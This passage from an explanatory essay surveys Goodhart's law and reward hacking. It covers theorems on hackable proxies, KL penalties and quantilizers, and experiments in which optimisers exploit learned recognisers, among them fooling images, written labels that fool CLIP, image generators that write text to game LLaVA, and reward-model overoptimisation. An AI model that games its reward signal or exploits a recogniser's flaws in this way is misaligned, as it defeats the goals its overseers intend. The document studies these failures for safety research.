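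The mild disappointment in the bell-curve example is one of four kinds of Goodhart's law in *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. They tend to appear in this order as optimisation gets stronger:

1. *Regressional*: a high score is partly luck, so the winner is worth less than its score.
2. *Causal*: the score usually goes with the target, but forcing the score up doesn't bring the target with it. Painting smiles on people wouldn't cheer them up.
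3. *Extremal*: the highest scores belong to options so unusual that the familiar connection between score and target no longer holds.
4. *Adversarial*: something actively exploits the score, possibly the machine's own planning.

Molecular smiley faces are an extremal case, and also an adversarial one if the planner searches for the recogniser's mistakes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that adversarial cases are particularly hard to see at low levels of optimisation, so a weak machine's good behaviour is poor evidence that its score is safe.

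### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

One way to keep a machine away from the recogniser's worst mistakes is to penalise it for straying from familiar behaviour. Developers of language models often do this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then train the language model to get high scores from it. This is fairly close to Hibbard's design, with the reward model as the recogniser. The language model learns to maximise

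average score − β × D,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and D is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. It is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to produce the outputs it now produces.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the old model has a one in 10^12 chance of producing an output with an error above 10,000. The new model produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, but D is only about 0.02. Its true value hardly changes, because 99.9 per cent of its behaviour is the same. A model can push its average score as high as you like, with a penalty as small as you like, by producing rarer and larger errors.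 If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, D would be about 50,000 for the same change in behaviour.

The proof shows only that such behaviour exists. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the penalty, which might still increase true value.

They also show that true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that error and true value are independent, neither is heavy-tailed and true value has no upper limit. But the result needs independence, as one of their examples shows. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre options, with true values between −1 and 1, get an error with a standard deviation of 2, while the score is exactly right for all the others. The error averages zero at every level of true value and isn't heavy-tailed. Yet about one option in a thousand is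 mediocre with a score above 6, while only about one in a billion has a true value above 6. A planner that insists on very high scores will therefore get mediocre options. Smiley faces are similar, since the objects with the largest errors are worthless.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, even when they used a program to search for high-scoring text. This is mildly reassuring, but the program could try only a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of true value. A limit on the score would rule out the unlimited gains in their theorem but not smiley faces, because a false smile only has to score slightly higher than a real one.

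### Whether every proxy can be hacked

The broadest theorem about proxies comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy can expect. They proved that if a machine can use any policy, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and the other is useless because it gives every policy the same score. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where reward depends only on the current step. It also holds for smaller sets of policies, as long as the set contains an "open set", which roughly means that the machine can adjust all its probabilities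 slightly in any direction. Considering only policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal doesn't avoid the problem.

This result means that almost any proxy is hackable, but a proxy can be hackable even when maximising it leads to the best policy. Suppose a machine can do nothing, tell a mild joke or tell a good joke. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so both rank the three actions in the same order. Now compare a certain mild joke, worth 1 on both, with a 40 per cent chance of the good joke and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1.2 by the true reward but only 0.8 by the proxy. The proxy is hackable because it ranks these two policies the wrong way round, yet a machine that maximised it would always tell the good joke, which is also the best policy by the true reward.

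Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a more useful definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the machine's existing behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy by the true reward, a test the joke proxy passes.

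Restricting the machine's options can make an incomplete proxy safe, but someone has to choose both the options and the proxy well. For any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth more.

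### Omissions and thin spikes

A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, shows much more serious harm, but for a narrower class of proxies. People care about several attributes of the world, and the proxy leaves out at least one. Both the true utility and the proxy are continuous and increase with every attribute they include. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility down to any level you name, or below it, if two conditions hold:

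- For every level of utility, the set of achievable states at or above that level is *compact*. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition holds if, for example, utility and cost are both sums with one term per attribute, the extra utility per unit of cost falls towards zero as each attribute increases, and the cost of adding more of an attribute never falls below some positive amount.

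The second condition matters a lot. Suppose utility is √smiles + √freedom, with 100 units to divide between them. An even split gives a utility of about 14.1. A machine that maximises only smiles will spend all 100 units on them, which gives 10. This loss is real but not catastrophic, because freedom can't fall below zero. The result is far worse if the omitted attribute can become deeply negative, as freedom from pain could.

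Grace thought learned proxies might include everything people care about, and the theorem doesn't cover proxies like that. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can still fail if they make the wrong trade-offs. In one of its examples, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but it gives so much weight to the number of meals that it serves as many as possible and leaves nobody satisfied. Such a proxy can lead to any achievable outcome where improving one attribute would mean worsening another, so it is dangerous only if people would hate some of those outcomes.

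Cross and colleagues also proved a result that closely resembles the smiley-face scenario. Suppose engineers accept a recogniser if it differs from people's judgement by more than α on less than a fraction β of sampled cases. However small α and β are, some recogniser passes this test and leads to the worst possible outcome when a planner maximises its score. One such recogniser matches people's judgements except for a very thin spike in the score around the state they consider worst. The test will almost never sample the spike, but a strong enough planner will find it. The proof assumes a continuous, bounded space of possible worlds, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and a test that spreads its samples out instead of checking particular points.

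So no pass mark on an average-accuracy test can guarantee safety. But the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a spike. Cross and colleagues call their construction unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. As with Yudkowsky's count of concepts, the remaining question is what networks tend to learn.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to show that failure is the normal result. They calculated how much information about people's preferences a proxy needs if a very capable machine is to maximise it safely. The minimum is

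(1/p) × K bits,

where p is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. K is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of safe alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

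The formula alone doesn't give such huge numbers. If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an unrelated goal gives about 0.01 (including an allowance for variation), the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes but none between them. Recognisers are useful because they generalise to new cases, so assuming such limits on generalisation already decides much of what Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

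Some of these results also support Hibbard's idea of a machine that keeps learning from people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that, in their model, people can guarantee steady improvement by regularly updating the proxy to cover whatever they currently care about most. This guarantee requires the machine to avoid wasting resources, change the world slowly compared with the updates, and leave people free to make them. Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligence would do the last two.

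### How low a smiley face would have to score

With molecular smiley faces, how the machine combines its scores matters more than the size of the error. A face made of 100,000 carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10^-21 kg, so the matter in a 70 kg person could make about 3.5 × 10^22 faces. If the machine adds up the scores of all objects and matter is the only limit, faces will give it a higher total than smiling people unless each face scores less than about 3 × 10^-23 of what a person's smile scores.

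A recogniser could be extremely good and still miss that target. If it gave each molecular face a billionth of the score of a real smile, turning a person into these faces would multiply the score by 35 trillion. Nobody could realistically label enough pictures to show that a recogniser was accurate to 23 decimal places.

A hard threshold gets rid of this problem. If the machine counts only objects that score at least half as much as a real smile, then even 10^22 faces that each score a billionth as much add nothing to the total. The planner now has to find a design that passes the threshold, but it can try a huge number of designs, and they needn't be tiny. If a 1 kg doll passed, the planner could still make 70 of them from the matter in one person.

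Hibbard proposed averaging happiness over recognised humans. This makes the faces worthless only if the recogniser doesn't classify them as human, and even a small error in the recogniser can be just as serious. Suppose the machine weights each object by how human it seems, and a smiley face gets a weight of 10^-20. Then 8 × 10^29 faces would count for as much as eight billion people. Their total mass would be 1.6 million tonnes, a small amount for a machine that can rebuild planets. A hard boundary around "human" would also prevent this, provided that no easy-to-make object falls inside it.

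### Choosing a good option instead of the best one

Another approach is to search less hard. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of familiar actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10 or 1 per cent.

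Picking from the top 1 per cent can make an action at most 100 times more likely than in the original distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times what it would be if the machine picked at random from that distribution. If people would propose mass-producing molecular smiley faces once in every 10^12 plans, the quantilizer would choose that plan at most once in 10^10 decisions, however high its score. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the top score.

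Applied to the million options described earlier, a top-1-per-cent quantilizer gives these average true values:

| Error | Highest score | Random choice from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4.35 | 2.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The quantilizer gives up almost half the value when the errors are harmless, but it does far better when they aren't. Marklund and colleagues proved a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information about people's preferences a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit can help a machine do better than an uninformed one, provided that the optimisation pressure is low enough. (The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.)

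The quantilizer's protection depends on the original distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy one would come from. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. Ten choices in a row from the top 1 per cent can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100^10, or 10^20, times more likely, so an original probability of one in 10^12 no longer protects against that sequence.

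Limiting the amount of optimisation also has drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect it to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of a system's planning, including the useful parts. The limit that makes smiley faces unlikely applies equally to brilliant ideas. If people would come up with a particular cure for cancer once in 10^12 plans, a top-1-per-cent quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10^10 decisions.

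## Experiments that set an optimiser against a learned recogniser

How hard a machine can safely search depends on what mistakes trained recognisers make. Researchers have studied these mistakes by having programs search for whatever a recogniser scores highly. Some programs have access only to the score, so they work by trial and error. Others use the recogniser's internals to calculate which small change would raise the score most. The experiments also differ in whether anyone corrects the recogniser during the experiment, as in Hibbard's 2004 design, or leaves it fixed, as in his 2001 design.

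### Pictures made from scratch

The best-known early experiment is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which used two networks that were good for their time. LeNet recognised handwritten digits with an error rate below 1 per cent. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, such as starfish and baseballs.

The optimiser was an evolutionary algorithm that used only the networks' scores. It kept the best picture so far for each category and altered one of these pictures at random. The network then scored the result. If the new picture scored higher than the current best in any category, it replaced it. The networks stayed fixed throughout.

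Within 50 generations, the search found pictures that LeNet classified as each of the digits with 99.99 per cent confidence, although to people they looked like television static. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations of altering individual pixels, its median confidence across the 1,000 categories was only about 22 per cent, though 45 categories reached at least 99 per cent. When the search instead built pictures out of regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same confidence as for real photographs.

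People couldn't tell what most of these pictures were meant to be, but the pictures did contain features of their intended subjects. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. The search had found features that set starfish apart from the other 999 categories and had left out the rest of the starfish. Many pictures repeated the same element, and the recogniser's confidence often dropped slightly when the researchers removed some of the copies.

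The search could have produced recognisable pictures, as Nguyen and colleagues had hoped. On a website called Picbreeder, people had used the same kind of patterns to draw recognisable objects, and AlexNet often classified those sensibly. The researchers' main explanation is that a classifier divides all possible pictures among its categories, while real photographs fill only a small part of each category. A picture can be nothing like a photograph of a starfish and still be well inside the network's "starfish" region. Yudkowsky had argued that labels leave open how to classify pictures unlike the training examples, and this experiment is some evidence that a trained network can classify them badly.

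The test was a little unfair because AlexNet had no "none of these" category. Its confidence scores had to add up to 100 per cent across the 1,000 categories, whatever the picture showed.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a search that used AlexNet's internals to calculate how to change each pixel. It found mostly unrecognisable pictures that scored 99.99 per cent, but the evolutionary search had reached the same score without this access. Averaging the scores of three networks didn't help much against the evolutionary search, which still found pictures that scored at least 90 per cent in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

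### A neuron for happiness

AlexNet is now very old, and it learned only to label photographs. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which had learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP's individual units, or neurons, by finding which pictures made each one respond. One responds to smiles and to pictures of words such as "joy". CLIP has dozens of these emotion neurons. As a group, they respond to facial expressions and body language in people and animals, and to drawings and written words.

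This is close to what Hibbard wanted in 2001, apart from the voices, and CLIP learned it without anyone designing a happiness detector. But the happiness neuron would make a poor source of value. It responds to signs of happiness whether or not anybody is happy, and Goh and colleagues warn that these signs don't necessarily match the mental state of anyone in the picture. A planner that maximised its response might not need a person at all. (That depends on whether a drawing or a word can score as highly as a real smile, and the fact that the neuron responds to all three doesn't settle this.)

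CLIP also has neurons for art styles, which respond to whether a picture is a drawing or a photograph. The network therefore contains the information needed to separate a real smile from a drawn one, even though the happiness neuron responds to both. This is a real example of Yudkowsky's distinction between discrimination and classification. It also gives Hibbard's side some support, because engineers could build a recogniser that uses both kinds of neuron. But they would have to know that drawings were a problem, and a photograph of a smiling doll might still fool the recogniser.

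Because the neurons respond to writing, a written label can override the rest of the picture. CLIP's top answer for one photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. With the word "pizza" written across the photograph eight times, its top answer was "pizza", at 83.7 per cent. Goh and colleagues tested several such labels on 1,000 photographs each:

| Text added to the picture | Category it was meant to produce | How often it worked |
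|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. The researchers did the optimising themselves, and CLIP stayed fixed. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by searching the network for neurons sensitive to text, but they found "shark" just by trying category names. Handwritten labels worked too, so they thought a six-year-old could carry out the attack.

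OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, says these neurons' ability to "generalize across the literal and the iconic" may be a double-edged sword. A system that couldn't connect a drawing of a smile with a real one would understand less about smiles. That connection is useful for writing captions, but dangerous in a recogniser used to decide what a machine should make more of.

Newer models still have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 per cent. It also describes a more recent attack in which a language model, acting as the optimiser, chooses the wording and puts it where it is likely to mislead the recogniser but will look natural to people. *QuISE* (2026) lists other attacks in which text in a picture changes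 how a model answers questions or gives it a different task. These results come from deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often models go wrong on ordinary pictures.

### Image generators that write the answer

People thought of the labels that fooled CLIP. In an experiment from 2023, an image generator found the same trick by trial and error. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Stable Diffusion like this:

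1. The generator makes a picture for a prompt, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".
2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, describes the picture in words.
3. Another program scores how closely the description matches the prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to raise that score.

The training used only the final score and couldn't see inside LLaVA, which stayed fixed.

The original generator never produced a dolphin riding a bike, but the trained one got much better at such prompts, apparently by applying what it had learned from easier ones. It also improved on animals and activities it hadn't been trained on. But nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, though nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may find simple cartoons easier to recognise, or that the generator had mostly seen animals do such things in cartoons. If the first explanation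 is right, the search was already drifting from real things towards simple pictures of them.

The clearest failure came when the prompts asked for a particular number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has "sixx ttutttas", a misspelling of "six turtles", above eight turtles. LLaVA takes in pictures through a version of CLIP, so it unsurprisingly shares CLIP's tendency to be misled by text in pictures. The generator learned to exploit this weakness without any explicit information about it.

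Black and colleagues dealt with such problems by looking through the saved versions of each generator and choosing the last one before the pictures got worse. This is a sensible way to make nice pictures, but it relies on a person who can see whether there are eight turtles.

The problem remained in newer systems. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent generator, Janus-Pro, against fixed recognisers. They trained one version to score highly on HPS, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. They trained another against GDino, an object detector, a third against a model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt, and a fourth against HPS and GDino together.

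The generators mostly improved on the measure they were trained on and got worse on others. HPS led to garish colours, while the object detector led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. All four versions produced distorted tennis rackets, extra limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head. Using two recognisers together made training more stable but didn't remove these faults, because neither recogniser reliably penalised them.

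To check this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people judged free of such faults and one that had them. They then recorded which picture each recogniser scored higher:

| Recogniser | Scored the better picture higher | Tie | Scored the faulty picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
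| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did worse. Hong and colleagues made the last recogniser, ArtifactReward, from about 200 example pictures, using a program to improve the question they put to a vision-language model. When they added it to the training, the generators' pictures became clearly more realistic. With HPS, for example, the realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58.

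This is an easy and useful fix for a fault people had already noticed. The same benchmark also shows that a flawed recogniser can still be useful. The original generator's realism score was only 0.36, so even training on HPS alone improved its pictures by this measure, although it also taught the generator to exploit some of HPS's mistakes.

### Measuring the turning point

Leo Gao, who had argued that an AI pursuing a goal would search for "the faciest possible thing", also helped to measure the effect of such searches on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied *over-optimisation*, in which true quality falls while the recogniser's score keeps rising.

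Asking people for the true quality at every stage would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stood in for them by comparing pairs of answers. The recognisers were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained to predict the gold model's judgements. One optimiser, *best-of-n*, generated n answers and picked the one that the recogniser scored highest. The other used reinforcement learning. Both optimisers worked only from the recognisers' scores, and the recognisers stayed fixed.

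D is again the KL divergence, and d is its square root. The gold score follows these curves:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. On the first curve, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. On the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

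For best-of-n, D is roughly log n − 1, so doubling the distance requires a far larger search. If quality peaked with the best of 150 answers, then under the formula it would return to its starting level with the best of about 26 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Nobody has shown that it holds for much larger searches.

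These curves help show what kind of errors the recognisers made. If the errors had been independent and followed a bell curve, quality would have kept rising. Instead it fell, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the recogniser's training data. For instance, a recogniser might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

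Larger recognisers were safer to optimise against, because quality peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped, but recognisers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The optimiser's size made little difference. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, quality peaked at almost the same distance for both. They tested only two sizes, however, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists other research in which more capable systems often exploited faulty rewards. Penalising the optimiser for straying from its old behaviour worked no better than stopping the training early.

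*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem persists in methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model to act as the recogniser. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, these methods produced similar curves, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them too.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find an equally neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If the recogniser learns from M comparisons, the improvement in true quality is roughly proportional to

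√(the smaller of log M and D).

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, recognisers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Because of the logarithm, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million would raise the limit on improvement by only about 24 per cent. Under the same rule, D shouldn't grow faster than log M. Since D for best-of-n is about log n − 1, the number of comparisons has to grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of options in the search. That is feasible for a chatbot choosing among a hundred answers, but hardly for a planner choosing among 10^20 designs.

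The proof behind the rule assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. Marklund and colleagues made a similar assumption about outcomes. Real recognisers do generalise, yet the rule still fits them well. But the experiments covered only answers to chat prompts, and a recogniser that generalised better might need far fewer labels.

These measurements leave out two of the dangers in the smiley-face scenario. A gold model that stands in for people can't reveal cases where people approve of something that isn't what they want. And Gao and colleagues thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a recogniser deliberately, so they warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

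### Relabelling and retraining

Several experiments come closer to Hibbard's 2004 design. Researchers find a recogniser's mistakes, label them, train it again and repeat the search.

Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling images, so that their networks could answer "none of these". This did not protect LeNet. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of its training pictures, but the search still found new ones that scored 99.99 per cent confidence. With AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88 to 12 per cent, although this worked only when the new category had about seven times as many pictures as a normal one.

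The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures in the new category, including recognisable ones, so its improvement came partly from learning to detect the kind of patterns that the search used. This made that particular search much harder, but it might not help against a search that made its pictures differently.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports better results from training the recogniser against the image generator as the generator improves. On a test of writing the correct text in a picture, this method scored 0.91, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning and up from the original generator's 0.58. Its pictures were also better by other standards. When both methods trained on a model of people's preferences, its pictures won 70 per cent of comparisons for image quality.

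For language models, Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the recogniser. If developers split a distance d into k equal rounds and retrain before each one, retraining should raise the gold score by β × d × log k. The formula also implies that if every round stops at its own peak, k rounds will produce k times the improvement of one. That would strongly support Hibbard's case, but it depends on α and β staying the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

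Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining directly, again with a gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected new judgements on the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the recogniser and optimised against it. Over-optimisation shrank and true quality improved, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method.

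Recognisers did best when they learned from the judgements of all previous rounds, not just the latest, so a machine that keeps relearning what happiness is, as Hibbard's would, shouldn't discard earlier judgements. Restarting the language model from its original state in each round was also safest. Models that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even though their recognisers had improved. Hibbard's machine would resemble these models, since it would keep its habits and plans while people corrected its idea of happiness.

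Yudkowsky had warned that corrections could come too late, but late corrections did no harm here because the bad answers were only text.

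## Whether greater capability makes a recogniser harder to fool

Late corrections would matter less if the recogniser made no exploitable mistakes. But a recogniser can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still be easy to fool. Hibbard predicted that a superintelligence would recognise things more accurately than a human, and he may well be right, but that accuracy wouldn't necessarily make it hard to fool.

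### Beating people at their own labels

People supply the labels, so they also decide what counts as correct. If a person and a machine disagree about whether a stranger in a photograph looks happy, usually the only way to settle it is to ask more people. A machine can still be more accurate than one person, in the sense that it gives the most popular answer more often.

Suppose people sort faces into seven emotions. Each person independently gives the most popular answer 80 per cent of the time, and spreads the rest evenly over the other six. If one person's labels serve as the test, a second person will match about 65 per cent of them, while a machine that always gives the most popular answer will match 80 per cent. The machine can't score higher unless it learns that one labeller's quirks. Using the majority's answer as the label would raise the maximum score, but the test would still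 measure agreement with people.

Hibbard's prediction is quite plausible if this is what it means, and it fits his later proposal to reward the machine for agreeing with the consensus. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models that handle both pictures and text on 11,072 faces from four standard collections. The best overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 61.55 per cent of the labels, while guessing would match about 13 per cent. Happiness was the easiest emotion to recognise. Eleven models recognised more than 80 per cent of the happy faces, and the highest score was 86 per cent. No model recognised much more than 20 per cent of the contemptuous faces.

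People disagree about these pictures, so a score of 61.55 per cent doesn't show that the model reads faces worse than they do. The top score ranged from 79 per cent on the easiest collection to 48 per cent on the hardest.

OpenAI's GPT-5 matched only 23 per cent of the labels, mostly because it called blurry faces neutral. Zhang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model specifically to read expressions, and it beat both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer general models may do much better than these, but the result suggests that greater general ability doesn't automatically give a machine a better recogniser.

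### Accuracy and robustness

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a recogniser still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each one within some limit. The usual limit is a shift of up to 8 steps on a scale of 255 in each colour value of each pixel, which people barely notice. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as horses and trucks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary network classified 94.78 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

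The main remedy is *adversarial training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described it as a contest between two players, in which the designer looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its label, θ stands for the network's parameters, and L measures how badly the network does. The attacker chooses a permitted alteration δ that makes L as large as possible. The designer chooses θ to keep L small anyway. In practice, training works like this:

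1. The attacker makes a small random change to a picture, then calculates which way to shift each pixel to increase the network's error.
2. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and trims any change that goes over the limit. On CIFAR-10, the attacker took seven such steps.
3. The designer adjusts the network so that it does better on the altered picture, which keeps its original label.
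4. Both players repeat this with more pictures, and the attacker always works against the latest network.

If L is small even for the worst permitted alteration, no permitted alteration can fool the network on those pictures. But the attacker may not find the worst alteration, so the guarantee depends on how good the search is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87 per cent of the unaltered pictures and 46 per cent of the altered ones.

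Their experiments support Hibbard in one respect, because larger networks were more robust. Small networks trained against a strong attacker sometimes put every picture in the same category. A robust recogniser needs a more complicated boundary between categories than one that only has to classify ordinary pictures correctly, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

Size alone didn't make the networks robust, though. Networks trained against a weak attacker, which took one big step instead of several small ones, had no robustness against the stronger attacker when the permitted changes were fairly large. They had learned to handle only the narrow range of alterations that the weak attacker produced. A planner that searches much better than the attacker used in training could cause the same problem.

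### Mistakes that make sense to people

An attacker can fool an ordinary network by adding what looks to people like faint static. Robust networks tend to make more understandable mistakes. In his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis cites an example from Mądry and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits. When the attacker could make larger changes, it removed part of a 9's loop so that the network read the digit as a 7 or a 4, and a person might well read it the same way.

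Davis describes Andrew Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on altered pictures with the wrong labels. For example, they changed pictures of birds until another network classified them as bicycles, then labelled them "bicycle". The new network did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned something true about bicycles from pictures in which people see only birds.

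An attacker can reverse such faint patterns without going over the limit, so adversarial training makes them useless to the network. The network then has to rely on larger features that people also use, such as shapes, and the attacker has to change the shape to change the network's answer.

Davis connects this to the danger of using a model trained to recognise good actions to guide an enormous search. He quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky predicted that trained networks would keep "weird squiggles" in their boundaries, and that no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work for altered pictures if the network was large enough and had enough data. By 2024, Davis thought the evidence gave some support to Christiano.

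In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent on CIFAR-10, up from Mądry and colleagues' 46 per cent seven years earlier. They predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly from there and stop near 90 per cent. Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

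Bartoldson and colleagues also found that flaws in the test caused part of the shortfall. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network, and could not reliably recognise the original category in 727 of them. Some of these had been altered into convincing examples of the wrong category, and most of the human and AI judges made the same mistake as the network. Without those 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5 per cent, while the team estimated that people would get 96.5 per cent right.

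That is still a big gap, but the comparison favours people. It includes only three people, assumes they would correctly identify every picture that the network did, and uses alterations that the attacker designed to fool the network. Nobody had searched for the alterations that would best fool those three people.

### Starting from nothing

A planner making molecular smiley faces wouldn't have to stay close to a photograph of a person. Salvatore and colleagues studied a search closer to this, which began with random static and changed it until a network put the picture in a chosen category with more than 90 per cent confidence. They then estimated the number of independent ways in which the resulting pictures varied.

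Real photographs in one CIFAR-10 category varied in about 10 ways by this measure. The pictures that an ordinary network accepted varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 ways, and those that the most robust networks accepted varied in about 250. The number of possible pictures typically grows exponentially with the number of ways they can vary. If each way had only two settings, 250 ways would allow about 10^72 times as many pictures as 10.

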